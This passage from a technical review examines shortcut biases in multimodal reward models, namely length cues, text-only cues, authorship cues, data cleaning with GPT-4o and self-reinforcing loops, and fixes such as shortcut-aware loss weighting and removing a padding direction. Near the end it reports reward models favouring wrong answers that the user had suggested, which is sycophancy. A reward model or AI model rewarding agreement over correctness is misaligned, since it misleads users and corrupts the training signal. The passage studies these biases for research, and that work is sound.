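They also varied the number of edits. With one changed word, the reward model picked the original caption in 82% of held-out pairs. With every editable word changed, about 14 per caption, it did so in 99.6%. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench was nearly the same (70.9% and 70.7%), so the harder one-word pairs were no more useful overall.

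A random swap can produce an unlikely combination of words. When Li and colleagues made the same kind of edit to image-generator prompts, a black motorcycle became purple. A reward model could learn to prefer the more likely wording without checking the image. Training a text-only reward model on the caption pairs would be a way to measure how often that works.

Wadhawan and colleagues used a language model to make more natural edits. For their 30,000 pairs, they gave GPT-4o a question, a reference answer and the type of task, but no image, and it changed only the words that mattered for the task. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes visible in the image." For colours, counts and captions, they kept a list of overused replacements and told GPT-4o to avoid them. Otherwise, a common replacement could become a sign of a rejected answer. People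 checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria.

| Dataset | Average word edits between the two answers | Average length difference |
|---|---|---|
| VAPR | 6 | 3 tokens |
| POVID | 30 | 16 tokens |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 tokens |

A small length cue remains in VAPR. The chosen answer is longer in 21% of pairs, by 10 tokens on average. In the other 79%, which probably include ties, the rejected answer is longer by only one token on average. When the lengths differ noticeably, the longer answer is therefore probably the chosen one.

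During DPO on POVID, the policy soon gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward in every pair. It improved more slowly on VAPR, as one would expect from a dataset with fewer easy cues. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VAPR scored 14.5 on NaturalBench, a test with paired images and questions, compared with 12.7 before training, 13.1 with POVID and 12.9 with RLAIF-V. Wadhawan and colleagues took the POVID and RLAIF-V models from earlier projects, so training settings could explain some of the difference. Stronger models also gained less, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by about 1% on average.

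### Why another image's caption doesn't work

A reward model trained on rejected captions that describe other photographs can match topics without checking details. Li and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why.

Suppose each caption has a topic $t$ and a version $c$, which is either accurate or inaccurate, and a share $\eta$ of all captions is accurate whatever the topic. Let $p_x(t)$ be how often topic $t$ appears in captions of image $x$, $p(t)$ how often it appears in the whole collection, and $b(c)$ the share of captions with version $c$. If rejected captions come from the whole collection, the ideal score is, apart from a constant,

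$$\log \frac{p_x(t)\,b(c)}{p(t)\,b(c)} = \log \frac{p_x(t)}{p(t)}$$

The accuracy term $b(c)$ cancels because the chosen and rejected captions are accurate equally often.

Now suppose that an edit switches the accurate version to the inaccurate one, or the reverse, without changing the topic, and that the original is always the chosen answer. The ideal score of the accurate version is then higher by

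$$\log \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If 90% of the original captions are accurate, the gap is about 2.2. A model can therefore learn accuracy from edited captions even when some of the originals contain mistakes.

### The length cue that remains

Li and colleagues' main recipe also includes rougher changes. Some rejected captions end with part of another caption, which makes them 18% shorter on average. Others have some sentences removed and the rest shuffled, which makes them 31% shorter. Across the whole set, rejected captions are about 5% shorter than chosen ones.

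Matching the lengths exactly would not fully solve the problem. In the earlier equation for the learned weights, each pair contributes the difference between its two answers' features. If the two answers have the same length, the pair contributes nothing to the weight on length, so it can't train the model to ignore length.

Comparisons with captions of other images in the same batch pair texts of different lengths, so they help set the weight on length. This weight had opposite signs in the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models. A better control would add pairs that differ in length, with the longer answer chosen in half of them for each type of question. A preference for long or short answers would then increase the training loss.

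### Labelling the policy's own errors

A policy's real mistakes may be very different from a swapped colour word. Li and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-VL policies write 16 answers to each question, which a program labelled as correct or incorrect. It compared answers with the known answer where there was one. For captions of photographs from COCO, a large labelled image collection, it checked whether the objects in the caption appeared in the labels. The researchers then paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question and retrained the 2-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting 3,462 pairs.

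The table shows how often captions mentioned an absent object. The default caption uses the most likely word at each step, and the other columns show results for the caption each selector chose as the best of 16.

| Caption prompts and policy | Default | 8B reward model trained on caption edits | 2B reward model retrained on the policies' errors | Automatic check itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B policy | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
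| First set, 8B policy | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second set, 2B policy | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Second set, 8B policy | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The retrained model lowered the rate by 5.1 points on average (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). When Li and colleagues left the second set out of training, the rate on that set still fell by 4.1 points, so the model hadn't just memorised its captions. But selecting with the automatic check itself would have lowered the rate by about 29 points, and the reward model achieved only about a sixth of that.

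The check is biased toward vague captions, because a caption that names few objects has few chances to fail, and the reward model could learn the same preference. The experiment can't rule this out, because it used the same check to measure the result.

The retrained model was worse at judging other models' answers. Its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped, as described earlier, and its accuracy on the hallucination part fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. Li and colleagues point out that 70% of the new pairs were answers to mathematics and college-level questions, so there was less training data for other skills. According to the abstract, scores fell on every reward benchmark, but accuracy on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%.

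With a 4-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues also avoided the loss on VL-RewardBench by continuing training from the reward model that had learned from caption edits. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.0%, while a version that learned only from the policies' errors scored 61.6%. At 2 billion parameters, starting from the earlier reward model made no difference.

Li and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter policy itself by running DPO on its own answers. With the automatically checked labels, the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 44.6% to 41.4%. It fell by almost the same amount, to 41.2%, when they paired and labelled the answers at random. An improvement after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good, and a control with random labels is worth running.

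### Cleaning existing data with GPT-4o

Public datasets are large and already paid for, so developers also try to repair them. For *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from three collections. They also compared the preferences with GPT-4o's judgements and discarded doubtful pairs. They then trained a temporary reward model on the remaining 200,000 or so pairs.

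This reward model then scored all the pairs. If it gave a chosen answer a low score, or scored the two answers almost equally, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. The process left 150,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe the process as relabelling by GPT-4o and object to its cost, but the rewriting matters more than the cost for bias.

Rewriting can create the authorship cue that same-model sampling removes, because GPT-4o writes every replacement for a chosen answer while the rejected answer stays unchanged. It also widens the difference between answers that were close in quality, so the reward model trains on fewer small differences. GPT-4o was not an independent checker either, because it had already labeled one of the three collections, the LLaVA-Critic data. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with and without the rewriting, so its effect on the reward model is unknown.

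### Alternating between cleaning and training

Zhang and colleagues clean public data with their own reward model, then retrain that model on the result. Several reward models first vote on each pair. Of the pairs where the vote favours the rejected answer, the researchers reverse the labels of the half with the strongest votes. Their own reward model then checks every pair, and those whose labels it agrees with stay. When it disagrees, several vision-language models judge the pair with the answers in both orders, and the majority decides.

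After training a new reward model on the cleaned data, Zhang and colleagues use it to check the whole training set again, including the original pairs, and then train once more. They added RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback in the first round, and WildVision and MM-RLHF in the second.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
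| Original data | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| Original and uncleaned public data | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| After the first round | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| After the second round | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

The final dataset has only about 13,000 fewer pairs than the uncleaned mixture, so the 5-point gap between them must come mostly from changed labels. Cleaning lowered the score on the benchmark drawn from MM-RLHF from 92.9% to 89.4%. The new labels may have weakened a cue specific to MM-RLHF or contradicted some of its annotators' real preferences.

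The cleaned public data added only 1.1 points over the original data alone. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench did not change. The gains came on the other two benchmarks, which both take some of their pairs from the datasets that Zhang and colleagues added. The researchers removed overlapping examples, but training on similar questions could still have raised the scores.

### Can a reward model confirm its own biases?

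The weak point of this loop is that it keeps pairs without outside review when the reward model's preferences match their labels. If the model and the original labeller have the same bias, the mistakes they both make stay in the dataset.

Suppose 100 labels in a dataset are wrong, and 80 of them favour the fuller answer. The reward model also favours fuller answers, so its preferences match 60 of those 80 labels and 5 of the other 20. The 35 labels it doesn't match go to outside judges, who correct 80% of each kind. That leaves 72 wrong labels, of which 64 favour the fuller answer, so the share has risen from 80% to 89%. Retraining on these labels could strengthen the bias, and a rise in overall accuracy could hide it.

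The 4.4-point gain on VL-RewardBench is somewhat reassuring, because people checked the benchmark's labels and a loop that only reinforced its own mistakes would be unlikely to improve that much. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining errors mostly favour one kind of answer.

One safeguard is to use reward models that were not trained on the data being cleaned. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean text-only preference data. One method took a vote among six outside reward models. Another used eight models trained on the dataset itself and removed the pairs with the smallest score gaps. To compare the methods, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score each resulting model's answers.

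| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs, using models trained on the same data | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove pairs that most outside models would reverse | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the labels of those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by outside vote gave the best score on all four datasets. It beat removal by models trained on the same data, even though Yeh and Li tried four removal rates for those models and reported the best. Reversing the labels was worse than removing the pairs every time, which is a reason to be cautious about the first step of Zhang and colleagues' loop.

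The outside models may share preferences with the reward model that scored the answers. When GPT-4o compared the answers instead, the outside vote still beat the models trained on the same data on three of the four datasets. Some results also look erratic. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models would reverse scored 3.27, while the majority vote, which removed those pairs and others, scored 8.48.

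Human labels provide a more independent check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another text-only project, trains a separate "gold" reward model on pairs that people have verified. An unverified pair passes the filter only if the gold model agrees with its label and either a group of AI judges or the current best reward model also agrees. About 5 million pairs passed. The gold model can still learn the human checkers' biases, but its training labels don't come from the model doing the cleaning.

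After each round, a loop like the one in DT2IT-MRM could also send a random sample of the pairs it keeps to people for relabelling. If the wrong labels they found favoured fuller answers more strongly from round to round, the loop would be reinforcing its own bias.

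## Training reward models to rely less on shortcuts

Cleaning and rebuilding preference data is expensive and tends to remove only the cues that someone has noticed. Developers can instead leave the pairs as they are and change how the reward model learns from them.

### Giving less weight to pairs that the wording settles

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues train two copies of the reward model side by side. Both start from the same weights and train on the same pairs, but one copy never receives the images. Its loss on a pair measures how badly the wording alone predicts the label. The method uses that loss to set the pair's weight for the copy that does receive the images:

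$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}}$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of the text-only copy, and $L_{\text{image}}$ is the same loss for the other copy, which trains on $w \times L_{\text{image}}$. The method treats $w$ as a constant within each update, so the model can't reduce its loss by changing $w$. After training, the developers discard the text-only copy, so scoring takes no more compute than usual.

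The table calculates the weight for four pairs. The last two columns show how strongly each pair pushes the model to widen the score gap. For a pair with loss $L$, the strength of this push is $1 - e^{-L}$, which the weighted version multiplies by $w$.

| Loss with image | Text-only loss | What could produce it | Weight | Ordinary push | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | The wording points to the wrong answer | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
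| 0.6 | 0.1 | The wording gives the label away | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Both copies fit the pair | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | Both copies fail, perhaps because the label is wrong | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The first two pairs have the same effect in ordinary training, but weighting gives the first almost five times the effect of the second. The third pair has a medium weight even though the text alone is enough to predict its label. This matters little, because a model that already fits a pair learns almost nothing more from it.

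The fourth pair is more of a problem because its label is wrong, and the formula gives wrong labels and hard but correct ones the same weight of 0.5. The mislabelled pair has about twice as much influence in ordinary training as the pair whose wording reveals the label, and the weights increase this to about seven times as much. The noise-aware loss described earlier for DPO has the opposite weakness, since it can reduce the influence of pairs that would correct a shortcut.

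The method also gives less weight to pairs in which the wording alone provides a legitimate reason to reject an answer. If a rejected answer contradicts itself, the text-only copy will soon detect the contradiction, and the other copy will learn less from the pair.

### What happens if both copies learn the same shortcut

The weights can reduce reliance on a shortcut such as the length cue in RLHF-V, where the longer answer is chosen in 67.8% of pairs. If the text-only copy has learned only this cue, its loss is 0.39 when the longer answer is chosen and 1.13 when the shorter one is. If the other copy has learned nothing yet, its loss is 0.693 on every pair, so the weights are 0.36 for pairs where the longer answer is chosen and 0.62 for the rest. After weighting, the longer answer wins only 55% of the time, and the reward bonus for length that minimizes the loss falls from 0.74 to 0.20.

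If the copy with images still learns the full length bonus, its losses match those of the text-only copy, every weight is 0.5, and the method is the same as ordinary training. The weights therefore discourage a shortcut but don't rule it out. They work best if the text-only copy learns the shortcut first, or if the image gives the other copy a better way to fit the pairs.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues argue that if both copies were trained perfectly, the weight would be about $1/(2-\rho)$, where the image resolves a share $\rho$ of the uncertainty left by the text. The weight would range from 0.5, if the image added nothing, to 1, if it resolved all of that uncertainty. But the pair whose wording revealed the label got 0.14, which is below this range. The argument describes ideal averages, and much of the method's effect may come from imperfect models partway through training.

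### Accuracy on new datasets

The experiments repeat the transfer tests described earlier, with reward models trained on VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V and tested on all three.

| InternVL2-8B reward models | Ordinary training | Shortcut-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Average in-distribution accuracy | 91.4% | 90.2% |
| Average out-of-distribution accuracy | 68.1% | 78.5% |

The gap between the two averages halved, from 23.3 to 11.7 points. Some loss of in-distribution accuracy would be expected if the model stopped using cues that work only on its own dataset. Out-of-distribution accuracy also rose in the smaller models, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 4 billion, compared with 10.4 points at 8 billion. The best-of-64 results described earlier improved too, so the benefit extended beyond pairwise tests.

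These results come from three datasets and one model family, InternVL2. Li and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training, so we don't know whether a simpler rule, such as giving less weight to every easy pair, would do as well. They also didn't test other kinds of shortcut. They suggest replacing the text-only copy with, for example, one that is given only the image, but that would still miss a cue that depends on the image and the wording together.

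*DynaCF* (2026) instead edits the surface of an answer while keeping its content, for instance by removing a greeting or an introductory sentence. It sets each pair's weight based on how much the edit changes the reward model's score gap, and updates the weight during training. This needs no second reward model, but somebody has to decide which surface features to edit, whereas a text-only copy can pick up cues that nobody has listed.

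### Adding preference data without images

Text-only preference data is much more plentiful than preference data with images. Adding it can improve a multimodal reward model, but it might also lead the model to judge responses by their wording.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *RoVRM*, trained a reward model in three phases. They used 20,000 text-only pairs first, then 10,000 pairs in which a caption replaced the image, and finally pairs from RLAIF-V that included the images. The caption phase still uses only text, but the model has to compare the answer with a description of the scene. For the first two phases, the researchers chose the pairs whose effect on the model's weights was most similar to that of the next phase's data.

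They then used the reward model to choose the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Reward model | LLaVA-Bench score | AMBER hallucination rate | Visible objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.7 | 37.1% | 50.3% |
| Trained on image pairs only | 73.6 | 29.0% | 50.8% |
| All three phases | 82.0 | 23.9% | 53.2% |
| Without the text-only phase | 71.3 | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| Without the caption phase | 78.0 | 24.9% | 51.8% |

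Dropping the text-only phase lowered the score on LLaVA-Bench by 10.7 points, but GPT-4 grades the answers there, and its preferences may resemble those in the text data. The phase helped less on AMBER, which checks objects without an AI judge. Still, the selected answers contained fewer hallucinations and mentioned more of the visible objects, so the reward model was not simply choosing vaguer descriptions.

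A reward model trained with no image pairs did worse, especially in reinforcement learning. But after the earlier phases, 5,000 image pairs were enough to match a model trained only on 83,000 image pairs. Text data can apparently replace much, but not all, of the image data.

*BaseReward* shows more clearly what text data leaves out. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate Qwen2.5-VL-7B reward model on each of several datasets and tested every model on questions with images.

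| Training data | Includes images | Hallucination (VL-RewardBench) | Preference (Multimodal RewardBench) | Safety (Multimodal RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR | Yes | 95.5% | 49.8% | 97.7% |
| RLAIF-V | Yes | 92.4% | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| R1-Reward data | Yes | 78.4% | 62.4% | 38.2% |
| Ultra-Hard | No | 62.6% | 57.3% | 60.2% |
| Tulu-3 | No | 60.4% | 61.3% | 94.7% |
| Olmo-2 | No | 57.6% | 61.5% | 85.4% |

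The text-only datasets did at least as well as MMPR and RLAIF-V at predicting which answer people preferred, but were far worse at detecting hallucinations. Overlap with VL-RewardBench may inflate the RLAIF-V result, though probably not by 30 points. Zhang and colleagues credit text data with improving mathematics and safety, but the table only partly supports this, because MMPR has the highest safety score.

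Their final model was trained on both kinds of data, with text-only pairs making up about a fifth of the total. It scored 92.2% on hallucination, so this amount of text did not prevent it from learning that skill.

*MSRL* applies the three-phase idea to reward models that write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained these models with reinforcement learning, first on 400,000 text-only pairs, then on about 20,000 caption pairs and 20,000 pairs with images or video. The table compares their results on VL-RewardBench with those of models trained only on the multimodal pairs.

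| InternVL3.5 model | Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Multimodal pairs only | 56.6% | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| 4B | All phases | 62.4% | 80.5% | 66.3% |
| 8B | Multimodal pairs only | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% |
| 8B | All phases | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% |

At 8 billion parameters, accuracy improved by 18.2 points on general questions and only 3.7 on hallucination, which looks like a gain in judging text. At 4 billion, the pattern reverses, with gains of 5.8 and 15.1 points. The full method also trains the model to write a caption before it judges, so the hallucination gain may not all come from the text data. When Wang and colleagues left out the text phase at 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 12.7 points on general questions and 4.8 on hallucination.

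These results don't show whether training on text data makes a reward model more dependent on text. It could weaken shortcuts specific to one multimodal dataset, because a cue that works in RLAIF-V may fail in a large and varied text collection. It could also make the model better at separating answers by their wording, and so lead it to rely less on the image. Higher accuracy is compatible with both effects. A direct test would take reward models trained with and without the text phase, remove the images from their test inputs, and compare how much accuracy each model loses.

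### Correcting one bias can create its opposite

The simplest correction for length is to adjust the reward model's score. Zhang and colleagues tried dividing it by the logarithm of the answer's length during training, but accuracy did not improve. One possible reason is that the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. Dividing by a larger number lowers a positive score but raises a negative one, so the same rule can penalise long answers or favour them.

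Filtering the data can go too far as well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five text-only reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct solution of about 171 words, and a version of the correct solution padded to about 477 words. They measured how often each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

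| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, shows the familiar preference for longer answers. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when that solution was padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, scored 25 points lower when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversed bias to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

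That explanation is plausible, but they did not train models with and without the curation. The padding could also have introduced mistakes, since a model wrote it. The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a general text benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose with length (correlation 0.267), perhaps because longer answers there are often better.

Multimodal reward models could easily overshoot in the same way, for instance after a one-sided length filter like the one used for IXC-2.5-Reward. After any correction, an audit should check for both the original preference and its opposite.

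### Removing a bias from the internal representation

The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction that needs no retraining. Just before the score head, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over padded correct solutions and over short ones, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$ that represents padding. They then removed that direction from every answer:

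$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the score head is linear, so that the score is $u \cdot h$ for some weights $u$, the new score is

$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h - (u \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

Suppose $u \cdot p = -0.4$, so the model penalises padding, and $p \cdot h$ is 5 for a padded solution and 2 for a short one. The padding direction lowers their scores by 2.0 and 0.8, so removing it eliminates a 1.2-point penalty on the padded solution relative to the short one. If a model rewards padding, $u \cdot p$ is positive and the same formula removes a bonus, so nobody needs to know in advance whether the model rewards or penalises padding.

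The correction raised accuracy on padded solutions for all four newer models, though the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Accuracy on short solutions changed by less than one point. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction made little difference when the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, with average accuracy rising from 62.1% to 62.8%.

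The same technique worked for expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the technique reversed nearly all of that drop. This could be useful for questions about images, where the honest answer is sometimes that a detail isn't visible.

The method did not work for agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models still favoured a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user had suggested it. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. They also class sensitivity to a particular model's writing style as too complex for a single direction to capture, so the method may not work for the authorship cues in multimodal data.

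All of these tests used text only. A developer could find a padding direction in a multimodal reward model by comparing long and short correct answers about the same image. But developers must identify a cue before collecting examples with and without it, and most text-only shortcuts other than length have not yet been identified. Removing the padding direction also wouldn't make the model use the image.

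### Describing the image before judging

A reward model that writes out its reasoning can describe the image first and then check each answer against the description. Zou and colleagues use a similar idea without training in BIRCH, a procedure in which a judge corrects both answers before comparing them.

For *MJ1*, Kumar and colleagues had a judge describe the images, list the claims in each answer, check each claim against the description, and then give scores. With an untrained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as the judge, accuracy was 66.2% on image editing and 55.1% on multimodal reasoning, up from 62.4% and 53.4% with free-form reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so the gain on multimodal reasoning could be due to chance.

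They then trained the model to follow these steps. It reached 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, higher than Gemini 3 Pro and well above the 64.6% listed earlier. The training rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for choosing the same answer when the two answers changed places. Kumar and colleagues argue that the second reward encourages the judge to use the image. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer would earn it too, so this reward mainly removes position bias.

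Their test with blank and shuffled images, described earlier, used only the structured prompt, so it doesn't show whether describing the image made the judge rely on the image more than free-form reasoning would have.

Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge could write a consistent description unrelated to the image, and that training on pairs it can judge from the text alone gives it no extra incentive to use the image. The training data therefore still matters. Park and colleagues found that a judge trained on answers with altered visual details did better than one trained on MMPR.

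*Grounding the Score* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the image from the effect of its description. It studies a reward model that receives a written list of visual facts and then scores each step of a solution.

| What the judge receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Image and written facts | 67.5 |
| Image only | 64.1 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.8 |
| Written facts only | 54.9 |
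| Neither | 47.1 |

The image adds 17.0 points when the judge has no written facts and 12.6 when it has them, so the facts partly replace the image as a source of evidence. Together, the image and the facts add 20.4 points, so the system makes more use of visual information overall. But the judge does worse with shuffled facts than with none, which suggests that it relies on the written facts even when the image contradicts them.

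*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) found something similar in policies that take video and sound as input. Rewarding each model for the quality of its own description of the input increased the effect of the images on its answers but did not eliminate shortcuts between sight and sound. Once a model had written its response, its preference between possible answers depended far more on that text than on the original input. If a reward model behaves the same way and misdescribes a clock as showing four o'clock, it will prefer the answer "four o'clock", however carefully it checks the answers against its description.
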